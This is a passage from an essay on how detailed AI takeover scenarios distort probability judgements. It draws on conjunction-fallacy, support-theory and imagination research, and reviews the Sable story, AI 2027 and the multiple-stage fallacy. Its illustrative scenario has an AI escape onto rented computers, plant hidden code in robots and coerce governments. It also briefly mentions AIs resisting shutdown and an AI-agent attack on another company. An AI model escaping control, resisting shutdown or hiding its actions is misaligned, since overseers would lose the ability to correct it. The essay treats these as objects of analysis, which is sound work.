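| Five unrelated categories, ranked first | 14 | 26 | 23 ("and are") |

The error disappeared when the wording was clear and students judged only one category, as Hertwig had predicted. It came back when they also had to judge other categories, even with clear wording, as Kahneman had predicted. Kahneman concluded that comparing categories makes people think in stereotypes, while judging a single category makes them analyse the words. Hertwig thought the unrelated categories had distorted the estimates. They still disagreed at the end, and the argument about "and" was still going ten years later, when Tentori and Crupi (2011) questioned a newer version of Hertwig's account in *On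 the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*.

Everyone in this dispute agrees that most people commit the conjunction error on the standard Linda problem. Across 17 conditions in ten studies that Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite, the median error rate was 87%. If Gigerenzer is right about why, people who call a takeover story "quite likely" may only mean that it is coherent. They would not be making a logical error, but nobody should then use their answer as a probability in a calculation.

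### Support from the evidence

Another explanation is that people correctly answer a related question, about how much the evidence supports a claim. Philosophers say that evidence confirms a claim when it makes the claim more probable than it was before. Linda's description confirms, in this sense, that she is a feminist. In *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*, Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008) argue that people usually judge confirmation soundly, but that these judgments lead them to a wrong answer about probability. They still regard that answer as a fallacy.

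To see how this differs from other explanations, suppose we add that Linda owns a pair of shoes. This is almost certain, but her description doesn't make it more so. If people roughly average the probabilities of the parts, they should commit the conjunction fallacy even more often with the shoes than with feminism. If they respond to support from the evidence, the shoes shouldn't lead them to commit it much. *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy* (Tentori, Crupi and Russo, 2013) reports four studies that tested these explanations against each other, and the results consistently favoured support from the evidence. Other experiments had found that such support had only a weak effect, though defenders of the theory dispute what those results show.

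The theory suggests that details borrowed from the news will be especially persuasive. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face is real evidence that AIs could break into another company, so that step in a scenario is more probable than it was before the attack. But a scenario that includes the break-in is still no more probable than the same scenario without that detail.

### Listing the ways something could happen

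The conjunction fallacy concerns details joined by "and", but a related effect appears when someone lists possibilities joined by "or". Tversky and Derek Koehler described it in *Support Theory* (1994), which holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. People tend to judge "death from a car crash, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" more probable than "death from an accident", even though both descriptions cover the same deaths.

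In this theory, each description has some amount of support in a person's mind, *s*. The judged probability that *A* is true, as opposed to *B*, is

*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

Breaking *A* into a list of cases usually increases its support, because the list reminds people of cases they had forgotten or draws their attention to cases they already knew. Breaking *B* into a list makes *A* seem less likely.

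*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) reports a test of this on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who read about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and they assigned 50% to "none of the above". The other half saw a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. Those three conditions and "none of the above" together cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" in the short list, but doctors assigned them a total of 69%. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the longer one.

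The longer list probably helped those doctors, since appendicitis is an obvious thing to consider. But attention to a possibility can also exaggerate it. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 doctors in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the chance of only one outcome:

- He dies in hospital: 14%
- He leaves hospital but dies within a year: 26%
- He lives for between one and ten years: 55%
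- He lives for more than ten years: 69%

Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the averages add up to 164%. Every group's estimate was also higher than the rates in the medical literature. In another study, where the only options were survival and death in hospital, the two estimates added up to 99%, as the formula predicts.

Listing the ways an event could happen doesn't always make it seem more likely. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that listing typical cases made no difference to people's estimates, while listing atypical ones lowered them. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found in six studies that spelling out the cases often made an event seem less likely, especially when people already had those cases in mind. Redden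 and Frederick think the longer description is harder to take in, and that people treat the difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely.

Suppose "the AI takes over somehow" has a support of 1 in a listener's mind, and "it fails" has a support of 4. The listener gives takeover a probability of 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Someone then mentions hacking, an engineered plague and a rigged election. This adds no evidence, but support for takeover doubles and the estimate rises to 2 / (2 + 4), or 33%. If a sceptic then lists ways to fail, such as getting caught, running out of money or losing to other AIs, support for failure might double as well, again without new evidence, and the estimate would return to 20%.

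A listener should raise the estimate a little if they had never thought of a rigged election, but not if they had already considered all three routes. A list consisting of diamondoid bacteria and a cold that makes people suggestible could easily lower the estimate, because those are not typical ways to lose a war. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break the alternatives to their favourite diagnosis into specific possibilities too, and to compare possibilities described in similar detail. The same advice would suit a debate about takeover, where each side usually lists only its own possibilities.

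### A takeover in seven clauses

The table below builds up a story about a hostile AI that a company has just trained. Each step has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have. The 80% figure is invented, and it is generous for most of the steps.

| Clause | What it explains | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI copies itself onto rented computers outside the company. | How it escapes | 80% |
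| 2. It earns money by writing software under false names. | How it pays the rent | 64% |
| 3. It buys a small robotics firm through a lawyer who never meets the owner. | How it gets machines | 51% |
| 4. The firm's robots are so cheap that power stations everywhere buy them. | How it grows | 41% |
| 5. An engineer finds hidden code in a robot, but her manager fires her and nobody follows it up. | Why nobody stops it | 33% |
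| 6. Within a few years, most countries can't keep their power on without the robots. | Why people can't switch them off | 26% |
| 7. The robots stop work, and the AI restarts them only for governments that obey it. | How it takes control | 21% |

The first and last clauses alone leave an obvious gap in the story, since a program on a rented computer can't stop a power station. Each of the other clauses fills part of that gap, so the story feels more convincing even as its probability falls from 80% to 21%.

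The engineer in clause 5 has the same effect as the smuggler's motive. A reader will wonder why nobody noticed, and she provides an answer. But the story now requires that she exists and finds the code, that her manager fires her, and that everyone else ignores her. Without clause 5, the story would also cover cases in which nobody looks at the code, or she finds it and takes a bribe.

Small errors at each step also compound, and nobody can judge steps like these to within ten percentage points. If each step were 90% likely instead of 80%, the whole story would be 48% likely. If each were 70% likely, it would be 8%.

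Sceptics can also misuse the multiplication by splitting steps without adjusting the probabilities. If they split each of the seven 80% steps in two and gave every half an 80% chance, they would get only 4% for the whole story. But describing a step in more detail doesn't make it harder for the AI, so its two halves must still multiply to 80%, or about 89% each.

The 21% applies only to this story. The AI might get its money by stealing, rent robots instead of buying a firm, or do without robots. If some other route would succeed in one in ten of the cases where this one fails, the chance of a takeover is 0.21 + (0.79 × 0.1), or 29%. If another route would succeed in half of them, it is about 60%. So a critic can't refute the general claim by showing that a detailed route is improbable, because every detailed route is improbable, including the one that turns out to happen.

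We can also make the story more probable by removing the details that make it vivid. For example, "it earns money by writing software under false names" becomes "it gets money", and "it buys a small robotics firm" becomes "it gets machines". If each of the seven vaguer steps had a 95% chance, the whole story would have a probability of about 70%.

Tversky and Kahneman also describe a tendency to favour an outcome that needs a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. A takeover plan succeeds in the first way and fails in the second, so readers will probably overrate its chances. They may also underrate the general claim that AI could take over, because it too could come true in many unlikely ways.

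One remedy is to ask about numbers of cases, as Hertwig and Gigerenzer did with the 200 women. We could ask people to imagine 100 worlds in which an AI like this one tries to take over, then estimate in how many it succeeds and in how many it succeeds by buying a robotics firm. Few would give a larger number for the second. In the health survey problem, Tversky and Kahneman cut the error rate from 65% to 25% by asking for numbers of men instead of percentages. The rate fell to 11% when people also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

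### A lower bound on probability

A scenario can also set a lower bound on probability, because by the conjunction rule AI takeover by some route is at least as likely as takeover by any particular route. Tversky and Kahneman count setting such bounds among the uses of scenarios.

But the lower bound is reliable only if the estimate it's based on is reliable. Suppose a reader finds the seven clauses so convincing that the story seems 50% likely, and concludes that a takeover of some kind must be at least 50% likely. The inference is valid, but the 50% came largely from how well the clauses explain one another. Dropping the details afterwards because they were only an illustration doesn't remove what they added to the estimate.

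Yudkowsky warned against overvaluing details in *Burdensome Details*, an essay from September 2007, long before he wrote *AGI Ruin*. The essay opens with a line from *The Mikado* about adding detail to an unconvincing story, which Tversky and Kahneman had also quoted. He describes a 1981 experiment in which 68% of people thought it more likely that Ronald Reagan would support unwed mothers and cut aid to local governments than that he would support unwed mothers. According to a summary in LessWrong's rerun of *Burdensome Details*, readers should learn to feel each added detail pushing a claim's probability towards zero. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky asks readers to think of their favourite futurist and count the details in that person's predictions.

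Yudkowsky can describe diamondoid bacteria and still follow his own rule, because his general claim leaves such details open. An entry on the Alignment Forum, also titled *Burdensome Details*, explains that each detail in a claim needs enough evidence of its own, while a claim can cover every version of the details it leaves open. But anyone who uses the bacteria to judge how likely the general claim is should apply his rule to them. The jet stream and the timer, which weren't in his 2008 version, make the story easier to picture but can only make it less likely to come true.

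## How concrete scenarios mislead audiences

Suppose two people hear the story about the AI that buys a robotics firm and takes control of the world's power stations. Anna finds it so easy to picture that she becomes far more worried about AI, although she has learned hardly anything new about what AI can do. Ben can't believe that power stations everywhere would buy the same robots, so he decides that AI takeover is nonsense. Both have treated one route as though it were the general claim that AI could take over, which leaves Anna too confident in that claim, given what she learned, and Ben not confident enough.

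### Imagining an event

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Students who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than the other students did, though the exercise gave them no new information about either candidate.

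In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict a major bowl invitation, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

Carroll's explanation is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Earlier researchers thought explaining an event made it seem more likely because the explanation supplied causes. But some of Carroll's students had to explain the event as well as imagine it, and their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it. A takeover story might therefore affect people like Anna just by giving them something to picture, however well its steps fit together.

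In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested. Afterward, people believed more strongly that the event they had imagined could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe later, though imagining it may have just made them want it more.

Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, found that the direction of the effect depends on how easy the disease is to imagine. Most adults can picture a plague because they lived through Covid-19, but few can picture proteins in a beaker assembling themselves into a factory. People who try and fail may end up thinking takeover less likely than they did before hearing the scenario.

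In these experiments, people answered questions about the event they had imagined, or one close to it. Anna's mistake goes further, from one route to the claim that some route exists. That step seems natural, but none of the experiments tested it.

### Experiments on beliefs about AI

Nobody seems to have published the experiment that would settle how much takeover stories distort people's views. It would randomly give people either the general argument or the same argument with a detailed route to takeover added, then ask everyone how probable the general claim is. Existing studies come close, but the direct evidence is thin.

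In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for thirteen minutes, Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department put counterarguments to him for about thirty-five, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most.

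| How much they had heard of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates. Kestin and Soares take the gain in confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. They may be right, and people hearing an argument for the first time have more reason to change their estimates than people who already know it. But Anna would also be more confident after her story. The survey had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt they ought to give a higher number afterwards. Soares was also summarising the whole case for danger,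 so the results can't show what a scenario would add to it.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly assigned readings to 111 AI experts. One reading came from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which Field chose as a vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future. Another was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Experts rated nine statements about AI risk before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned, if they changed at all, and Field found no significant difference between the readings. One respondent complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could probably have detected only a large difference.

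The general public didn't change its views much either in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal series of polls of about 570 Americans. Each person gave a probability that advanced AI would wipe out or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument and answered again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3%. In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same.

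Arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of hand raised estimates the most, followed by arguments about dangerous new agents, which most takeover stories describe. The appeal to expert opinion did worst. A commenter suggested this may have been because it gave 5% as an example of what experts believe. The median estimate beforehand was 11%, so the 5% figure may have led many people to lower their estimates.

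Some people read a control text about how AI might contribute a great deal to music production. They rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments for AI being a threat, though it was among the worst at raising estimates. A listener may therefore call a takeover story compelling without believing it any more than before.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested news headlines in three much larger experiments, with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. People who read five headlines about AI as an existential threat rated AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe than people who saw no headlines. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference was 0.28 in one study and 0.25 in another. On a scale from 1 to 10, it was 0.31, but this was not statistically significant after correcting for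 the number of hypotheses tested. Headlines therefore seem to have a small effect, and a long story might have a larger one.

A frightening story can also make people expect something it doesn't describe. In a pilot reported in *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, about half of 42 people from a LessWrong chat channel imagined being a US president whose advisers want to attack China because of a runaway Chinese AI. They then rated four kinds of US-China cooperation as 5 to 9 percentage points more likely than the other participants did. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the idea that a crisis makes some people think about solutions.

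Some studies report much bigger changes because they ask people how much they have changed. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, 79% said they were more concerned after about three minutes with material on catastrophic AI risks. People are prone to say yes to a question like that. When Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang varied the year in which people were told to expect transformative AI, from 2026 to 2060, earlier dates made workers only slightly more worried about their jobs, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

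A proper test of how takeover stories affect people's estimates would have to be large. If those estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Asking everyone for an estimate before and after reading a story would reduce that number, but people might then try to be consistent with their first answer.

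### "Unreality" and "Hollywood movie plots"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the danger seriously but has described feeling some of what Ben felt. In a passage that titotal quotes, he lists whirling knives, diamondoid bacteria and endless paperclips, and says that futurism has an "unreality" to it and that AI risk "had a lot of that for me". titotal takes him to mean that such technology feels unreal but may still be developed. Émile Torres, by contrast, took the oddness of the same bacteria as a reason to reject the argument.

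The wording can make this reaction worse. titotal points out that "diamondoid bacteria" sounds like an established scientific term, so someone may look it up, find nothing, and conclude that the speaker is making things up. They would be right about the phrase, and might then distrust everything else the speaker said.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that most people find takeover stories hard to relate to. Nobody has experienced nanomachines taking people apart. Films offer a comparison, but they may lead audiences to associate AI takeover with superhero villains. Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, who saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall.

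That result is useful to campaigners, but it doesn't show that people find the general claim improbable. People can believe that AI might kill everyone and still care more about their jobs. The test also compared themes, so it didn't compare an abstract warning about extinction with a detailed story about it.

Yudkowsky worries that some listeners will accept the story and start working out how to beat the AI. When he rejected pandemics as a substitute for nanotechnology, he said he was nervous that they would make people think of "Hollywood movie plots", with heroes who defeat the disease and hunt down the AI's hiding place. These listeners would miss that the plague was a lower bound and that in real life "you just fall over dead".

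The commenter who had tried pandemic stories on fewer than ten people thought this was the smaller problem. More of them understood that humans winning in films doesn't mean they would win in reality than accepted anything like Drexler's nanotechnology. Another commenter noted that nanomachines also remind some people of Hollywood. A third would rather have listeners think we could stop a plague than think the main scenario is far-fetched, because the speaker can answer the first objection with another plausible route.

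A handful of conversations is not conclusive, but the commenters' preference is consistent with what Sherman and colleagues found, since a plague is easier to imagine. That also makes a plague more likely to leave listeners like Anna overconfident. The commenters were asking which story persuades more people, and a story can persuade people without making their views more accurate.

An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the "wonderful stories" in popular books on superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about but don't necessarily describe the greatest risk.

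### Reviewers on Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* devotes a whole part to its scenario, and some reviewers treated that as a weakness in the case. The Spectator's reviewer calls the argument "not well developed", connects the parables that open the chapters with Yudkowsky's past as a writer of fan fiction, and describes the middle of the book as a "near-future sci-fi scenario". Barnett and colleagues expected a book with that title to be full of evidence, and complain that it relies on parables and analogies and spends one of its three parts on a story. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds the book full of "examples that don't quite make sense".

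These are fair criticisms of a book meant to prove something. A story about Sable isn't evidence that Sable could exist, and those pages could have presented evidence instead. The criticisms are reasons to think the book hasn't proved its claim, but Ben would be wrong to conclude from them that the claim is false.

Kraus calls several of the story's assumptions unrealistic: the company does no real safety testing on an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, hundreds of businesses adopt it just as carelessly, intelligence agencies detect its cyberattacks but blame human hackers, and a plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. He still concludes that it is "far too early for skeptics to declare victory".

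The takeover scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes little difference to some readers. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, calls it a "sci-fi parable" and notes how hard they try to explain that it is only one possibility. The reviewer had never found it implausible that a superintelligence could defeat us, and recommends the book to people who find that implausible.

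### Remedies

Authors often label a scenario as an illustration, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. There is some evidence that people can enjoy fiction without adopting its view of the world. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018), in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, asked 78 people about conspiracy theories, 37 after watching an episode of *The X-Files* and 41 before. Those who had already watched it were no more inclined to believe in conspiracies, but a study this small could easily have missed a modest effect. *Leave the world(view) behind, but keep the words* also found no difference between people who answered before and after a film. The paper suggests that factual grounding may matter, since Oliver Stone's film *JFK* did affect viewers' beliefs.

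Other evidence suggests that a label isn't enough. Carroll's students knew they were only imagining an election result, but imagining it still influenced their predictions. *Socio-technical context for insertable devices*, on technology that people put inside their bodies, argues that science fiction shapes what people think such devices can do, even though few would say they got their beliefs from it. So a label makes an author's intention clear and gives critics less excuse for treating a story as a forecast, but it may not stop a reader like Anna from being swayed.

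Another approach is to make the story more realistic. AI in Context changed parts of the Sable story for its video, partly to make Sable more like current AIs. The page that accompanies the video, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists sources on how realistic the story is and links to critiques of the book. This should help sceptics like Ben, who can check the parts they doubt. It could also make Anna's error worse, if factual grounding makes fiction persuasive. Evidence that AIs resist being shut down supports one step of the story, and readers may take it as evidence for the rest.

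Giving several routes also helps Ben, because he can reject one and still have others to consider. Commenters in the discussion about pandemics recommended keeping a few routes in reserve for this reason. No experiment has tested this advice on takeover stories. Research on listing possibilities is a reason for caution, because a list can raise people's estimates when it contains nothing new to them and lower them when its examples are strange. Including ways an AI could fail as well as ways it could win would make the comparison fairer.

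Authors can also state the general claim before describing a specific route to takeover. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains why superintelligence would be dangerous before it presents its scenario. *AGI Ruin* uses the same order within a single point. In both cases, many critics still focused on the example, though they might have done so even more if it had come first.

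Asking for separate probabilities has the best support, although that support is indirect. Hoes and Gilardi's first study asked people how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. The researchers realised that this question might mix up a problem's likelihood with its severity, and their last study asked about capability, likelihood and impact separately. People answered the three questions differently. They thought AI was less capable of causing existential catastrophes than immediate harms, and less likely to do so, but rated the impact of the two about the same. A single question about how worrying AI is would not have shown this difference.

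For a takeover story, the two questions are how likely this route is to work and how likely it is that at least one route would. Suppose Anna and Ben each gave the general claim a 20% chance at first, and both give the robotics story a 2% chance of working. If Anna's 20% left that route out completely, adding it can raise her estimate to 22% at most. A larger rise would make sense only if the story also showed her that she had overlooked other routes, and then she should be able to name some. If Ben's 20% already included the route, ruling it out lowers his estimate to about 18%. To get from there to "nonsense", he would need an objection that also applies to the other routes.

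## How writing a scenario can mislead its author

Imagine that a writer named Clara invented the story about the AI and the robotics firm. She has spent far longer with it than Anna or Ben did, and she started with the ending, in which an AI controls the world's power stations. She added the robotics firm, the lawyer and the engineer later, to connect that ending to a program on a rented computer.

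Whenever Clara found a problem in the plot, she changed something in the middle and kept the ending. Each change felt like progress because it fixed the problem, but it also added another event that had to happen for the ending to follow. She soon forgot the drafts in which the lawyer got suspicious or nobody bought the robots. By the time she finished, she had removed every point where the story could have gone another way, and the ending felt inevitable.

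Authors can avoid some of this by working forwards. The *AI 2027* team wrote each period of their scenario from the one before, then threw the result away and did it again. They weren't aiming for a particular ending, so they didn't have to make events fit one. But each step still follows from earlier steps that the team made up, so an early mistake affects everything after it.

### Explaining something that hasn't happened

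Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people to explain imaginary events and then judge how likely they are. In an early experiment by Ross and colleagues, people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and wrote explanations of why a patient might later have done something such as commit suicide or give money to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but they still came to think it more likely.

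Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments of this kind and found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. He argues that you can't explain why something happened without assuming, for the moment, that it did. While people hold that assumption, it changes how they frame the problem, weigh the evidence and look for further information, so they give other possibilities less consideration. If he is right, any task that makes someone treat a hypothesis as true, as Clara did for weeks, is enough to raise their confidence in it.

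An experiment in *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) shows how explaining one possibility can make people overlook the others. In it, 307 students read files on two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful. Each file included four of the firefighter's answers from a test of willingness to take risks. Two answers were risky and two were cautious, so the files showed no link between risk-taking and success. Some students then had to explain why risk-takers make better firefighters, others why they make worse ones, and others why risk-taking makes no difference. Another group explained two of these in turn, and a control group did mathematics problems. Afterwards, all the students estimated the real correlation between risk-taking and success, from −1 to 1, and gave their reasons.

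| What the students explained | Average estimate of the correlation | Mentioned that risk-taking might help | Mentioned that it might hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 | 81% | 35% |
| Why risk-taking helps | 0.65 | 100% | 9% |
| Why risk-taking hurts | −0.17 | 45% | 76% |
| Why it makes no difference | 0.29 | 47% | 17% |
| Any two of these | 0.26 to 0.33 | 68% to 83% | 21% to 46% |

Only one in eleven of the students who had explained why risk-taking helps mentioned that it might hurt, compared with one in three of those who had explained nothing. The students who had given explanations were no more confident in their estimates than the others, so they had no sense that the task had affected them.

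Writing a second explanation brought the estimates back to the level of the control group, which had written none. Those estimates were still wrong. The control group saw a link that wasn't in the files, presumably because people expect firefighters to be bold. Writing an alternative can undo the effect of writing the story, but it doesn't correct the beliefs the author started with.

In another study, 548 students read about an upcoming match between two imaginary school football teams. Students who explained a big win for one team came to think that team more likely to win. Those who also explained a narrow win for the same team did not show this bias, even though they still remembered more facts in that team's favour. Hirt and Markman conclude that a second explanation reminds people that the result is open, so they think of further possibilities themselves.

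These were short tasks about firefighters and football, whereas an author who spends months on a takeover scenario may also learn something. Clara might find that power companies check the equipment they buy less carefully than she had thought, and she should then raise her estimate. New information can't explain the students' results, since they all had the same files. Real authors get new information while also getting practice at believing their own story, and they can't easily tell which of the two has changed their minds.

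### When every future seems likelier

One detailed story can make its ending too convincing, and consultants sell companies exercises in writing several as a remedy for overconfidence. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for studying expert forecasting, tried such exercises on political experts, who worked through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in *Mind Wide Open*.

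Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the different outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one outcome has to happen. Afterward, the average expert on Canada gave probabilities that added up to 158%. The experts had raised their estimates for every future they had imagined, including events that didn't happen.

In the earlier study of doctors in Tel Aviv, each doctor judged only one outcome, so none could have noticed that the average probabilities added up to 164%. Tetlock's experts each judged every outcome. An expert whose probabilities added up to 158%, and who gave a break-up 40%, could divide by 1.58 and get about 25%. The probabilities would then add up to 100%, but the forecast would still be distorted if the exercise had inflated some outcomes more than others.

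This seems to contradict Hirt and Markman, whose students' judgments improved when they explained a second outcome. The results may differ because of how people gave their answers. The football students marked a single scale that ran from a certain win for one team to a certain win for the other, so they couldn't rate both teams as more likely to win. Tetlock's experts gave each future its own number, so all the numbers could rise together.

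Tetlock calls experts who draw on many ideas "foxes" and those who rely on one big theory "hedgehogs". Foxes usually forecast better, but the specialists among them did worst here. Hedgehogs scoffed at the odder scenarios and so kept their estimates down. However, *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) found that experts with a strong commitment to a theory were also more likely to deny that history could easily have gone differently. An author who finds a dozen takeover routes interesting may therefore overestimate their likelihood, as the foxes did, while an author who is sure that every route ends in disaster may dismiss plausible alternatives.

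Scenarios don't always inflate confidence. In three field studies, Phadnis and colleagues (2014) had experts use several scenarios to judge real long-term investments in American transport. The experts' confidence didn't consistently rise or fall. They became more or less favorable to an investment depending on how it performed in the scenario they used, and they came to prefer investments that left later choices open. But they were judging what to build, which can be done well without knowing how likely each scenario is.

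### Three timetables

Some people who wrote about these technologies also gave dates, which we can compare with what happened. But a wrong date doesn't show that someone committed the conjunction fallacy, because showing that requires two probability estimates from the same person, one for a whole story and a lower one for part of it.

In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. He was wrong, even though a latest date should have been a safer guess than a most likely date. This looks like an ordinary forecasting error, since plenty of people have been too hopeful about a technology they admired. The guess concerns one technology and one date, so it doesn't suggest that he found a longer story more probable than a shorter one.

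The Nanofactory Collaboration planned to have commercial nanofactories by 2030, after a series of stages that began with placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. This is closer to a scenario, because each stage depends on the one before, and planners who think every stage is likely can easily overestimate the chance of completing them all. But the plan went wrong at the first stage, since the collaboration's experimental team never placed the two atoms. A date in a research plan is also partly a goal, and 2030 is still more than three years away.

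*AI 2027* is different again, because it was published alongside its authors' own estimates. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out in April 2025, meaning he thought AGI was as likely to come after that year as before it. The team considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year, which is compatible with a later median. By November 2025 his estimate was about 2030, and in April 2026 the team moved their dates earlier again. Kokotajlo didn't expect the story's events to happen on schedule, as someone who had confused it with the forecast would have, so he avoided the conjunction fallacy at least about dates.

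The revisions also don't show that writing a detailed story made the team expect too much. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Even Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

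Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress, including people trained to distrust stories, which suggests that vivid stories are not the main source of error about AI. However, Todd's comparison covers things like test scores and revenue, not whether an AI could win a fight with humanity. Accurate predictions about the pace of progress are some reason to trust the early chapters of *AI 2027*, but much less reason to trust its account of bioweapons and drones.

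### "More plausible, and thus less realistic"

Yudkowsky and Soares write on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that every detail in a story is an "opportunity for that story to be wrong", and they give this as a reason for several of their choices for Sable.

*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that Sable's rise was made slow on purpose, so that the plot would feel more plausible to readers. Galvanic, the fictional company that trains Sable, could simply have told it to improve itself as much as possible. Sable might then have become superintelligent almost at once, and the plot could have skipped most of two chapters. The piece calls this faster version entirely plausible, and notes that most of the world learned of the atomic bomb only when one fell on Japan. It adds that reality can be stranger than a novelist would dare to be, citing a real headline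 about Elon Musk's company xAI, which released a pornographic anime companion and won a Defense Department contract while its chatbot was calling itself Adolf Hitler.

When they call the story "more plausible, and thus less realistic", they mean that readers will accept it more readily but that it is less like how things actually happen. Adding a dozen bizarre events wouldn't make the story more accurate, because they would almost certainly be the wrong ones, so an author does best to leave them out.

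This is a sensible account of why the details are there, but it may not protect the people who wrote them. The participants in the experiment with the psychiatric patients knew that the event was made up, and explaining it still changed their estimates. Koehler attributes the harm to treating a hypothesis as true while working on it, which any storyteller has to do, however they label the result. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly answer that they believed the general claim long before they invented Sable, so that story can't have given them the belief. But Yudkowsky has been describing mail-order nanotechnology since at least 2008, and nobody can say what he would think now if he had never worked out a route.

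The story's slow pace requires less capability from the AI at any given moment, which makes the story a safer lower bound. But it also requires more events, such as a plague that nobody traces back to Sable, and each added event is another way the story could be wrong.

The parts of the Sable story also have different purposes. According to the list of questions on If Anyone Builds It, Galvanic is fairly careful in order to give Sable a challenge, while the ending is an "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". The ending, with its microscopic factories and probes, is therefore the nearest thing to a forecast in the story, but it is also the part furthest from anything people have built. It is still a guess about what physics allows rather than what will happen.

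### The multiple-stage fallacy

A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by splitting an outcome into many stages, giving each a modest probability, and multiplying them to get a probability near zero. Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy in a 2016 Facebook post.

His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiplied together come to about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. On Silver's figures, his chance of passing the other two was then 25%, but traders on prediction markets put it at about 75%.

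Yudkowsky sees three errors in arguments that multiply the probabilities of a series of stages. People forget that each probability should assume that all the earlier stages succeeded. They leave out other ways to reach the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities because 90% sounds overconfident, which lets anyone make an outcome look impossible by adding stages.

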